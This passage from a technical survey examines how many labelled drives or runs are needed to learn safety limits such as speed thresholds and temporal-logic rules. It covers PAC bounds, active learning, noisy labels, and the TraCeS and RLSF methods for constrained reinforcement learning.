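This applies if, for example, each limit can take 100 values and the officer's real limits are among them, which makes $N = 100^k$.

Both bounds hold for any distribution of drives, including one that consists only of incidents. In that case, the number of labels is the number of labelled incidents, and ε is an upper bound on the miss rate. The table compares both bounds with those for the strictest rule, again with ε at 1% and δ at 5%.

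| Upper limits ($k$) | Safe drives for the strictest rule, by the four-step proof | Safe drives for the strictest rule, by the scenario approach | Incidents for any consistent rule, 100 values per limit | Incidents for any consistent rule, by VC dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 299 | 761 | about 8,300 |
| 2 | 738 | 473 | 1,221 | about 16,600 |
| 16 | 9,230 | about 2,300 | 7,668 | about 132,400 |

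The columns differ far more in how many drives must be collected than in how many labelled examples are needed. If one drive in 1,000 is an incident, collecting 9,230 safe drives takes about 9,240 drives, while collecting 7,668 incidents takes over 7 million. An auditor who has sixteen limits and trusts the template has little choice but to use the strictest rule and accept its false alarms.

How far could a better algorithm reduce these numbers? Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, show that for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every algorithm needs at least

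$$\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon}$$

labels for some distribution. Their proof constructs an unhelpful one. Nearly all drives are of a single uninformative kind, and a share of $8\varepsilon$ is divided equally among $d-1$ rare kinds. A smaller sample probably includes no more than half of the rare kinds. The algorithm can only guess about the others, and it guesses wrong half the time, which makes its average error at least $2\varepsilon$. A yard could resemble this if each limit mattered only in its own rare type of drive.

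Blumer and colleagues give another lower bound, $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. With sixteen limits and ε and δ both at 1%, this bound is 456 labels, while Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' bound is 47. The four-step proof shows that about 11,800 labels are enough. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues did not seriously try to find the best constants, so 456 is not a realistic target.

Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled how the number grows. Apart from a constant factor, the best possible algorithm needs

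$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labels. His algorithm trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, later proved that bagging, a common technique that votes among rules trained on random resamples, does equally well.

The verdicts of a majority vote may not fit the template, which is a drawback for an auditor. Suppose three rules have upper limits of 3.0 and 12 degrees, 3.2 and 10 degrees, and 3.4 and 8 degrees. Two of them accept a drive at 3.0 and 10 degrees, and two accept one at 3.2 and 8 degrees, so the vote accepts both drives. It rejects a drive at 3.2 and 10 degrees, which only one rule accepts. No single pair of limits gives these verdicts, because any pair that accepts the first two drives also accepts the third. For this reason, *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and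 an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) treats learners that must return a rule of the prescribed form as a separate problem.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) reports that the smallest rule covering the positive examples achieves the optimal rate without a vote whenever the overlap of any two rules is itself a rule of the same form. Upper limits meet this condition because two sets of them overlap in a third set, made up of the lower limit for each quantity. The factor $\ln k$ in the four-step bound therefore comes from the method of proof and does not reflect additional trajectories needed to learn the limits.

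### When no threshold fits perfectly

If the officer mislabels a drive, or doesn't judge by speed alone, there may be no limit that fits all the labels. If some limit does fit them all, the auditor can rule out any candidate that contradicts even one label. Otherwise, every candidate misclassifies some drives, and the auditor has to estimate the candidates' error rates closely enough to tell which is lowest.

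Estimation takes many more labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, measuring one rule's error rate to within ε with confidence $1-\delta$ takes at most

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

labels. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, this is 18,445, compared with 299 when a single limit fits perfectly. Halving the tolerance doubles the requirement when there is a perfect fit but quadruples it when there isn't. For a whole template, the optimal rate is $(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simply choosing the rule with the fewest mistakes achieves the optimum in this case.

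The auditor needs far fewer drives if the mistakes are rare, as Blumer and colleagues also point out. By the usual normal approximation, measuring an error rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 drives if the rule misjudges half of them, 1,800 if it misjudges 5%, and 380 if it misjudges 1%. A few wrong labels therefore don't raise the number of drives needed from 299 all the way to 18,445.

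The guarantee is also weaker without a perfect fit, because it only keeps the learned limit's error rate within ε of the lowest error rate the template allows. If the best speed limit misjudges 8% of drives, the learned one will misjudge at least 8%, however many labels are used.

### Why counting the thresholds is not enough

For upper limits on different quantities, the VC dimension equals the number of blanks in the template, but not in general. "Speed at most $a$ and speed at most $b$" has two blanks, but only the lower limit matters, so the dimension is 1.

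The grace-period template, "speed never stays above $c$ for longer than $s$ seconds", also has two blanks, but its VC dimension is infinite. Suppose there are eight pairs $(c, s)$, each with a higher speed and a shorter time than the one before. A drive can stay above each of the eight speeds for slightly more or slightly less than the allowed time, in any combination. Three drives can therefore be designed so that each pair gives them a different one of the eight possible labellings. The same construction works for any number $n$ of drives, using $2^n$ pairs.

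Blumer and colleagues prove that when the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of labels is enough for every distribution of drives. This matters less in practice because real vehicles don't produce speed profiles designed to make learning hard, and an auditor doesn't need $c$ and $s$ to unlimited precision. If each can take one of 100 values, there are 10,000 pairs, and the finite bound of 1,221 labels applies.

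The number of labels needed also depends on the speeds of the labelled drives. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) defines a support constraint as a sample whose removal would change the solution, and its guarantee depends on the number of support constraints. For the strictest speed limit consistent with the labels, the only support constraint is the fastest safe drive. The auditor could get the same range of consistent limits from only two of the slower vehicle's six labelled drives, those at 3.0 and 3.4.

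Suppose the real limit is 3.3. In one yard, safe drives peak evenly between 1.0 and 3.3, and the fastest of 59 falls short of the real limit by about 0.04 on average. In another yard, only one safe drive in 100 peaks above 3.0. There is then a 55% chance that none of the 59 does, which leaves the learned limit at least 0.3 too low, and it takes 299 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing even one above 3.0. The bound on false alarms is the same in both yards. (Choosing which drives to label could help, and is the subject of the next section.)

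### Bounds for temporal logic and learned constraints

Recent work on temporal logic offers guarantees, but they don't establish how many labelled runs are needed to learn STL thresholds. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, study computing time and show that finding a formula that fits the examples is NP-complete for three common logics when the formula may combine conditions without limit. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) guarantees that any formula its algorithm returns is consistent with the sample, but this guarantee doesn't bound the formula's error on future runs.

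*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) proves a PAC guarantee for STL, but its training examples are formulas paired with a system's known probability of satisfying them, and the aim is to predict that probability for a new formula. Roy and Huang study a closer problem, with labelled traces and a finite set of candidate formulas, but those formulas have no numerical thresholds. They also note that an earlier method by Linard and Tůmová, which learns STL rules by asking for labels, has only experimental evidence that it converges. The general bounds above therefore remain the most useful for a template made up of upper limits.

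*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) is about training a controller under a limit on how often it may break a rule. It proves that, in the worst case, finding a controller that is exactly safe takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where ρ is the margin by which the constraint can be satisfied, not STL robustness. The samples are individual state transitions from a simulator, not labelled runs, so the number doesn't apply to the officer's task.

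Stronger assumptions can replace labels altogether. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) infers a single numerical limit from one expert trajectory, assuming that the expert performs the task as well as the limit allows. An expert who gains by going faster will travel at the speed limit, so a single run can reveal the limit. The method closely recovered the limit in three of four simulated tasks. In the fourth, where the demonstrations fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well, it estimated −2.05 when the true value was −3.0.

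## Can choosing which trajectories to label reduce the number?

The auditor learns nothing new from most labels on randomly chosen drives. If only speed matters and the officer has accepted a drive that peaked at 8 metres per second, the officer will predictably accept one that peaked at 5. Choosing drives carefully can reduce the number of labels needed to learn a single speed limit from thousands to about ten, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for the final test.

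### One speed limit

Suppose the officer's real limit is 8.5, the auditor knows only that it lies between 0 and 10, and recorded speeds are accurate to 0.01. A helper who knows the limit needs to show only two drives, a safe one at 8.50 and an incident at 8.51. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension as the number of examples such a helper needs for whichever rule in the template takes the most examples to teach. The examples must work for any learner that returns a rule consistent with them. Otherwise the helper and the learner could agree on a code where a drive at 8.5 means "the limit is 8.5".

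A learner can narrow down an unknown limit by requesting a drive at the midpoint of the remaining range each time. The first drive is at 5, which the officer labels safe, so the second is at 7.5 (safe) and the third at 8.75 (unsafe). Ten requests divide the range by 1,024, so the limit lies between 8.496 and 8.506.

With random drives, the auditor has to wait for one that peaks close to the limit. If the peaks are spread evenly between 0 and 10, one drive in 1,000 peaks within 0.01 below the limit, so the auditor needs 2,995 drives for a 95% chance of including one.

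| Who picks the drives | Labels for a precision of 0.1 m/s | Labels for a precision of 0.01 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A helper who knows the limit | 2 | 2 |
| A learner who may request any drive | 7 | 10 |
| Chance (95% confidence) | 299 | 2,995 |

*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) makes the same comparison for a single threshold. The error after $n$ labels shrinks roughly as $1/n$ when the examples are random and as $1/2^n$ when the learner requests them, while a teacher needs only two examples.

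The helper's two drives are a minimum, not a realistic plan, because an officer would already have to know the limit to pick them. Goldman and Kearns show that a learner who requests labels cannot identify every rule with fewer labels than the teaching dimension, because a helper could have shown the same examples the learner requested.

The learner can choose from recorded drives instead of staging new ones. Dasgupta describes the usual method in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, which is to collect many unlabelled examples and then choose which ones to label. The auditor could record 2,995 ordinary drives, sort them by peak speed and find the change from safe to unsafe by repeatedly halving the list. This takes at most 12 labels. At two minutes per replay, the officer spends 24 minutes instead of about 100 hours. The resulting limit is as accurate as if the officer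 had labelled every drive, but the vehicle still has to make all 2,995 drives.

Dasgupta observes that, in all the cases where he finds a large saving, it is enough to pick a random example whose label is still uncertain, rather than one that gives an exact halving. For the 2,995 drives, this would take about 15 labels on average.

### Several limits, and rules that are hard to find

For a template with both a lower and an upper limit on each of $d$ quantities, Goldman and Kearns prove that a helper needs $2 + 2d$ examples. Two are safe examples at opposite corners of the permitted region, and each of the others lies just outside one of the region's $2d$ faces. If there are only upper limits, the same reasoning gives one safe drive, plus one incident for each limit, or 17 drives for the sixteen limits of the previous section.

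A learner could search for each of the sixteen limits separately, while keeping the other fifteen quantities at values that the officer has already accepted. With 1,000 possible values per limit, that takes 160 labels. It also shows which limit each incident crossed. By comparison, the scenario approach needed about 2,300 random safe drives just to keep false alarms below 1%. (The vehicle must be able to vary each quantity on its own, and a works-yard vehicle may well tilt more whenever it corners faster.)

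Choosing drives helps much less when the unsafe region is small and could be anywhere. Suppose the yard has 1,000 zones, at most one of which is forbidden, and each drive visits one zone. A safe drive rules out only the zone it visited. If no zone is forbidden, even a helper who knows this must show 1,000 safe drives to prove it. Goldman and Kearns use a similar example to show that teaching can be hard even when the VC dimension is only 1. They also show that the difficulty disappears if the learner knows that exactly one zone is forbidden, because a single incident then identifies it.

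Dasgupta's general result explains the difference between the speed limit and the zones. It considers all pairs of candidate rules that disagree on more than a share ε of drives. A drive is useful if either label would eliminate at least one rule in each of a large share ρ of these pairs. In the worst case, any learner needs at least about $1/\rho$ labels unless it has an enormous supply of unlabelled drives. For a single threshold, ρ is one half, but for a narrow forbidden region it can be as small as ε, and when it is, choosing which drives to label is no better than sampling at random.

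Starting from one recorded incident can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a trailer sways only in a narrow band of speeds, and one drive in 1,000 reaches its top speed in that band. An auditor who samples drives at random would label about 1,000 on average before finding the first incident. The auditor can then find the two edges of the band by repeated halving, which takes about ten labels per edge. An auditor who starts with an incident from the yard's accident log can skip the random search.

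### Asking about traces on which two rules disagree

Roy and Huang apply the idea to formulas about events, where the learner must find the form of the rule instead of a threshold. The method has five steps:

1. The teacher labels ten initial traces.
2. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels so far, and takes the smallest as its current hypothesis.
3. It compares the hypothesis with another formula on the list, and searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such trace, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without using a label.
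4. The teacher labels the trace. At least one of the two formulas must be wrong about it, and the program discards that formula along with every other formula on the list that gives the wrong verdict. If the hypothesis was wrong, the rival replaces it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing left on the list differs from the hypothesis. The program then freezes the hypothesis and tests it on fresh traces.

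In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the hypothesis is that a delivery must eventually follow every pickup, and the rival hypothesis is the correct rule. The program shows the user a run with two pickups and then one delivery. The user rejects it, which eliminates the first hypothesis because that hypothesis allows the run.

Roy and Huang tested the method in 5,540 runs on 36 target rules. For 20 of the targets, a trace could contain any sequence of events, and the other 16 belonged to four simulated environments. Without hints, the method found a formula equivalent to the target in every run that used the five steps above. It needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten when any sequence was possible, and 2.5 in the simulated environments.

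These numbers are small because one label can eliminate a large part of the list. The worst-case guarantee is much weaker, since it promises only that each label removes at least one distinct meaning. For the largest targets, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. Exact halving would reduce a list of that length to a single formula in 23 labels, and the largest targets took 20.9 on average, including the initial ten. (Many of the formulas were different ways of writing the same rule.)

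The exhaustive comparison in step 5 is important for finding the right rule. A shortcut that stopped when the three highest-ranked rivals gave no useful trace saved at most four labels on average, but it found the right rule in 64 to 100 of 100 runs without an environment and 40 to 64 of 80 runs with one. The failed runs stopped while lower-ranked formulas still disagreed with the hypothesis.

Using correct hints from the teacher about the type of mistake to narrow the search also reduced the number of labels needed, by 10% on unrestricted traces and 16% in the environments. But incorrect hints used this way lowered the success rate to 74 of 100 runs and 43 of 80. Using hints only to decide which rivals to compare first did no harm, even when the hints were wrong.

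Because the teacher was a program, every label was correct. The search also covered formulas up to one size larger than the target, so the candidates always included the right one. Roy and Huang leave human teachers, noisy labels and an unknown target size to future work.

The same procedure would work for a speed limit if the auditor listed the possible limits. A drive that peaks at 3.2 would break a limit of 3.0 but not one of 3.4, so that drive would be labelled next. The choice of rival would matter far more than it did in Roy and Huang's experiments, where it changed the average number of labels by at most 3%. A program that always compared neighbouring limits, such as 3.00 and 3.01, might eliminate only one candidate per label.

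### Learning STL rules and obstacles from requests

Linard and Tůmová had already used queries to learn STL rules in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their learner builds a decision tree, generates signals and queries whether each one satisfies the target rule. According to Roy and Huang, it also needs someone to judge whether its current rule is equivalent to the target and, if not, supply a counterexample. An officer who can't state a speed limit would struggle to do that. Linard and Tůmová also direct their queries at the system under test because they want to model its behaviour, whereas for a safety limit the officer would have to answer them.

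Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, request demonstrations instead of verdicts. An expert takes the shortest route the obstacles allow from a given start to a given goal. Where the route bends around an obstacle, it touches the obstacle's edge and so reveals part of the boundary. A Gaussian process uses these points to estimate the rest of the boundary and the uncertainty in each part.

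To choose the next demonstration, the program draws several plausible boundaries from the Gaussian process and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then places a start and a goal so that a short route between them should touch the boundary near that point. The right placement depends on whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards there, which is unknown, so the program requests one demonstration for each case.

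Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For three obstacle shapes and a simulated wheeled robot, their method classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test points correctly, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for random choices. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19% and 94.23%. The advantage was much smaller for a rectangular obstacle and a simpler robot, with 97.62% for their method and 96.92% for random choices. These are shares of points in space, so they don't measure how many dangerous trajectories each learned boundary would accept.

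The method needs no violating runs, which helps an auditor who wants fewer incidents. But it assumes that the expert takes a locally optimal route and that the program knows what the expert is minimising. A cautious driver who leaves a metre of space around a loading bay would make the bay look a metre wider than it is. In the simulations, an optimiser with access to the true obstacles produced the demonstrations, so this problem could not arise.

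### Requests that are impossible or dangerous

A learner may request a drive that the vehicle can't make, such as one at full speed through a tight bend with no tilt. Roy and Huang avoid this in their environments by requesting only possible traces. The learner then can't distinguish rules that differ only on impossible traces. In their taxi task, for example, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" give the same verdict on every possible trace. This ambiguity is harmless until a change to the vehicle makes new behaviour possible.

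Dangerous requests are a bigger problem in the yard. In the search for a limit of 8.5 metres per second, four of the ten requested drives were incidents, although none exceeded the limit by more than 0.25. If the limit had been 1, the first request would have exceeded it by 4.

The auditor can reduce the number of incidents by requesting more safe drives. With at most $k$ incidents in $t$ drives, a search can distinguish

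$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{t}{i}$$

possible intervals for the limit. The next table applies this to the 1,000 intervals of 0.01 between 0 and 10.

| Most incidents the auditor will allow | Most drives the search can take |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

With one incident allowed, the vehicle must start slowly and go 0.01 faster on each drive until the officer objects. With two, it can take steps of up to 0.45 until the first incident, then go back and take steps of 0.01. No drive exceeds the limit by more than 0.45, and 45 drives are still far fewer than 2,995.

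Choosing from existing recordings causes no extra incidents. A simulator could also produce the replays, if the officer judges simulated drives the same way as real ones.

### Mistakes close to the limit

Halving soon leads to drives close to the limit, where people are most likely to make mistakes. An officer may have no trouble labelling drives at 5 and 12 but may be guessing at 8.49 and 8.51. The last few of the ten labels would then add no real precision.

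An early mistake does more damage. Suppose the officer wrongly accepts the third drive, at 8.75. The search then never goes below 8.75. The officer correctly rejects the remaining seven drives, and the search ends with a limit between 8.75 and 8.76. All ten labels are consistent with that limit, so they don't reveal the mistake. Random drives would probably include many incidents between 8.5 and 8.75, which would reveal it.

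The seven identical verdicts at the end are a warning sign, because a correct search would produce such a run less than 2% of the time if every limit were equally likely. Checking for an error would take only one more label, from showing the officer the drive at 8.75 again. Whether the second label would reveal an error in the first depends on what caused the error, which the next section discusses.

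### Chosen drives cannot serve as the final test

The drives that a learner requests are not a random sample of the operating distribution. If the real limit is 8.5, a rule of "at most 8.2" misjudges three of the ten drives in the halving search, an apparent error rate of 30%. Its true error rate is 3% if the peaks of ordinary drives are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

The bias can also hide errors. If the officer objects to sharp turns as well as to speed, some incidents will happen at 3 metres per second. A halving search that has moved up to 8.5 will never select a drive at 3, so the officer has no opportunity to correct the template.

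*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford) corrects for this kind of bias with weights. Suppose the officer labels every drive that peaks near the learned limit and a random one in 20 of the others. Counting each drive in the random sample as 20 makes the estimated error rate correct on average. The estimate is less stable than one from a simple random sample of the same size, since a single unexpected incident at low speed also counts as 20. Weights can't correct the bias of a halving search, because most drives have no chance of selection.

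The auditor therefore still needs 59 fresh, randomly drawn incidents for the zero-miss test, even though twelve well-chosen labels may be enough to set the speed limit.

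## What can be learned when labels are wrong, coarse or all of one kind?

A single wrong label can leave no limit that fits all the labels, or make the wrong limits fit. If the officer labels the slower yard vehicle's six drives correctly, every limit from 3.0 up to 3.4 fits. The table shows what happens if the officer gets one wrong.

| Mislabelled drive | Wrong label | Limits that contradict the fewest labels | Labels contradicted |
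| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | unsafe | 3.0 to 3.4 | 1 |
| 2.8 | unsafe | 2.1 to 2.8, or 3.0 to 3.4 | 1 |
| 3.0 | unsafe | 2.8 to 3.0 | 0 |
| 3.4 | safe | 3.4 to 3.9 | 0 |
| 3.9 | safe | 3.0 to 3.4, or 3.9 to 4.4 | 1 |
| 4.4 | safe | 3.0 to 3.4 | 1 |

If the officer mistakenly marks the drive at 2.1 unsafe, no limit fits all six labels, because it would have to accept 3.0 and reject 2.1. Choosing the limits that contradict the fewest labels still finds the right range. Mistakenly marking the drive at 3.4 safe is more dangerous. Some limits still fit all six labels, so the mistake doesn't show, and every one of those limits lets a real incident through.

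### Fitting a rule to imperfect labels

When no limit fits every label, an algorithm can use a soft loss, which penalises a rule for each label it contradicts instead of ruling it out. The count of mistakes is one such loss, and the robustness penalty used for gradient search is another. Unlike the count, the robustness penalty grows with a mistake's distance from the limit, so one absurd label can outweigh several sensible ones. Suppose the officer marks the drive at 4.4 safe. The count is still lowest for limits from 3.0 to 3.4. The robustness penalty with a margin of 0.2 is lowest from 3.2 to 3.7, and the squared version is lowest at about 3.83, which accepts the incident at 3.4. An auditor who uses gradient search should therefore recheck the labels with the largest penalties first.

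*Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) uses a MaxSAT solver to minimise the number of misclassified traces. A MaxSAT solver finds a solution that satisfies every hard logical condition and as many soft ones as possible, by weight. Here the hard conditions ensure that the solution describes a well-formed formula. Each of the $N$ labels is a soft condition with weight $1/N$, so the total weight of the violated conditions is the share of traces that the formula misclassifies. The method tries formulas of size 1, then size 2, and so on, and stops at the first that misclassifies no more than a chosen share κ.

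These formulas describe sequences of events and have no template, so wrong labels cause a different problem. Gaglione and colleagues point out that a large enough formula can fit any set of labels, even wrong ones, by spelling out how each positive trace differs from each negative one. An exact search on noisy labels therefore tends to return a complicated formula or run out of time. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) reports a test on 148 samples from 12 known formulas, with 5% of the labels flipped. With κ at 10%, the MaxSAT method was orders of magnitude faster than the exact one, and it usually found a formula when the exact method reached its 15-minute limit.

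κ needs care when incidents are rare, because a rule that accepts every drive can still fall within it. Gaglione and colleagues' method allows unequal weights, so an auditor could prevent this by giving the incidents half of the total weight.

The recording can also be wrong when the label is right. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) treats each recorded trace as a group of possible traces that differ from it in at most $k$ places, and looks for a formula that classifies at least one trace in each group correctly. The same idea applies to learning a speed limit. If the speedometer can be off by 0.3 in either direction, a safe drive recorded at 3.0 shows only that the limit is at least 2.7, and an incident recorded at 3.4 shows only that it is below 3.7.

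### Random mistakes and mistakes near the limit

Suppose the officer presses the wrong key on a random share η of drives. Only drives that peak between the real limit and a rival limit help to choose between them, because the two limits agree about all the others. Each of these labels favours the real limit with probability $1-\eta$ and the rival with probability η. After $m$ of them, the real limit leads by $m(1-2\eta)$ votes on average, while chance can easily shift the lead by about $\sqrt{m}$. For the lead to be several times larger than the chance variation, $m$ has to grow in proportion to

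$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information.

The factor is only a rough guide. Ruling out one rival that misjudges 1% of drives takes 299 correct labels for 95% confidence. If 10% of labels are wrong, Chernoff's bound, a standard result about sums of random votes, gives about 750, or 2.5 times as many.

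If each label is wrong at random with probability $\eta < 1/2$, collecting more labels helps because the true safety limit still fits them best on average. A rule that misjudges a share $e$ of drives contradicts an expected share $\eta + (1-2\eta)e$ of the labels, which is lowest when $e$ is zero.

Even a few mistakes near the limit can be much worse. Suppose the real limit is 3.2, but vehicles look slower in the replay than they are, so the officer accepts every drive up to 3.4. If 1% of drives peak between 3.2 and 3.4, only 1% of the labels are wrong. But a limit of 3.4 fits every label, and collecting more labels only makes the auditor more confident in it. If the officer instead guesses at random between 3.2 and 3.4, the labels in that range don't favour a wrong limit or help to find the right one.

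Asking the officer to label a drive again helps with only some mistakes. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the camera angle makes the vehicle look slow, the officer will probably give the same wrong answer all three times, and a second camera would be a better check.

Wrong labels also distort the zero-miss test of a finished specification. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is an incident and the officer mislabels 1% of drives at random. On average, 1,000 drives then produce about 11 labelled incidents, of which 10 are really safe. A perfect specification would accept those 10 and appear to miss 91% of incidents. Rechecking the 11 drives takes little time, but incidents that the officer labels safe are harder to find because they are mixed in with nearly 1,000 safe drives. If the officer and the specification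 are both too lenient near the limit, the specification will miss these same incidents, and the test will make it look better than it is.

### Whole-run verdicts and TraCeS

For the template "always, speed at most $c$", one verdict per run is enough to learn $c$, because the verdict depends only on the run's peak speed. Training a controller without a template is harder because a rejected run may contain a thousand steps, and the verdict doesn't identify which ones to penalise.

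Low and colleagues address this with TraCeS, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They assume that a violation can't be undone, so once a run has become unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. A neural network then estimates the probability that a run of $T$ steps is still free of violations, as a product with one factor for each step:

$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t, \qquad 0 \leq p_t \leq 1.$$

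A factor near 1 means the step added little evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 means it added a lot. Suppose a four-step run has factors of 1, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product, 0.44, is the estimated probability of no violation, and the third step accounts for most of the reduction. The network is trained only on verdicts for runs or parts of runs, but it can learn which steps indicate a violation by comparing runs, because steps that are common in accepted runs can't explain a rejection. It also keeps a summary of the run so far, so a speed that lowers the estimate only slightly at first can lower it more after a long spell above the limit.

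Low and colleagues want the expert to accept at least a share $d$ of the controller's runs, which they set at 90%. Standard methods for training under constraints work with sums of costs, not products of probabilities, so they define a surrogate cost for each step, $\tilde{C}_t = -\ln p_t$. In the example, the costs are 0, 0.02, 0.69 and 0.11. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

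$$\ln \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t p_t\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln p_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\ln d$, the left-hand side is too. Training therefore constrains the controller's average total surrogate cost to at most $-\ln d$, which is 0.105 when $d$ is 90%.

This can be much stricter than the original requirement. Suppose 90% of runs have an estimated probability of 1 and the rest have 0.001. The average probability is just over 90%, but the average surrogate cost is 0.69, far above the limit of 0.105. To meet that limit, no more than about 1.5% of runs could have a probability of 0.001, with the rest at 1. The extra strictness applies to the network's estimates, so it doesn't help if the network is wrong about what the expert would accept.

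To save labels, TraCeS collects them for the runs where its cost estimate is least stable. The network gives each step's cost as a distribution instead of a single number, and the program selects the runs whose total cost has the highest ratio of standard deviation to mean. With 1,000 labelled runs on each of 12 tasks, this selection kept the average cost within the permitted level on all 12, while random selection failed on two.

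### How many labelled runs TraCeS used

In the experiments, a program labelled the runs. It counted the time steps in which the simulated robot was too fast or out of bounds, and rejected a run once the count exceeded 25. TraCeS was given neither the counting rule nor the limit. Low and colleagues compared it with a simpler zero-knowledge baseline, which separately estimates a penalty for each step and a threshold. Adding the same constant to a run's estimated penalty and to the threshold leaves the baseline's prediction unchanged, so many wrong combinations of penalty and threshold fit the labels. Low and colleagues also tested RLSF, a method by Chirra and colleagues that is given the threshold. The table gives the average number of violating steps per run for the eight main tasks, with the number of labelled runs in brackets.

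| Task | TraCeS | Zero-knowledge baseline | RLSF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointCircle1 | 16.2 (5,830) | 25.3 (12,000) | 1.6 (3,244) |
| PointCircle2 | 19.8 (5,465) | 22.7 (12,000) | 2.6 (3,422) |
| CarCircle1 | 11.3 (4,005) | 28.2 (12,000) | 33.8 (7,479) |
| CarCircle2 | 11.9 (4,341) | 44.0 (12,000) | 20.2 (7,601) |
| Ant | 19.5 (4,657) | 20.3 (6,000) | 5.8 (9,036) |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 (2,749) | 99.7 (6,000) | 0.5 (4,349) |
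| Hopper | 17.1 (2,993) | 284.2 (6,000) | 20.4 (6,690) |
| Walker2d | 24.1 (5,735) | 16.7 (6,000) | 0.3 (15,227) |

TraCeS stayed within 25 on all eight tasks, while the baseline did so on three, despite having more labelled runs on each one. On two of four further tasks, TraCeS used more labelled runs than the baseline.

These counts understate the labelling effort. On the eight main tasks, each labelled run had a verdict every 20 steps, and on the other four, every 5. A HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps and so has 50 verdicts, which makes about 137,000 for the 2,749 runs. A person wouldn't have to give all 50 separately, because a violation can't be undone and it is enough to mark the first checkpoint at which the run has failed. But that is still more than a single verdict on the whole run. With 5,000 runs and a verdict only at the end of each, TraCeS stayed within 25 on two of four tasks,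 and HalfCheetah averaged 50.8. The counts also leave out the labelled data that trained the network before the controller began learning. (TraCeS also stayed within the limit on the four tasks where Low and colleagues tried it without this head start, but earned less reward than with it.)

With 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline did so on two. This often lowered its reward, which on Walker2d was a quarter lower than with the full set of labels. The average cost can also be below 25 when some training runs exceed it. On PointCircle2, the eight training runs had an average cost of 22.1 and a standard deviation of 17.7. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that wide means at least one of the eight exceeded 25.

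Low and colleagues tested wrong labels by flipping each verdict with a fixed probability, again with 1,000 labelled runs.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which fits three of the four tasks but not Hopper, where 5% noise pushed the average over the limit. At 20%, only Ant stayed within the limit. Random flips are also a fairly mild test because they can produce contradictory verdicts. For example, a flip might make a run unacceptable at step 20 but acceptable at step 40, even though a violation can't be undone. An officer who consistently misjudges the limit produces no such contradictions.

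Only one experiment used a human labeller. A person watched HalfCheetah runs and rejected any in which the robot fell over within 150 steps. Each method was trained three times with 100 labelled runs, and the person then judged ten new runs from each resulting controller without knowing which method had produced them. The TraCeS controllers stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs (67%), compared with 15 (50%) for RLSF and 10 (33%) for the baseline. The 95% intervals for TraCeS (47% to 83%) and RLSF (31% to 69%) overlap widely. A fall is also easy to see, so the experiment gives little evidence about labels that require fine judgement.

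An auditor can't read a speed limit out of the TraCeS network. But the zero-miss test works for any rule that accepts or rejects runs, so it would also work for the network if it were frozen and set to reject every run whose estimated probability of a violation is above 50%.

### RLSF, which knows the threshold

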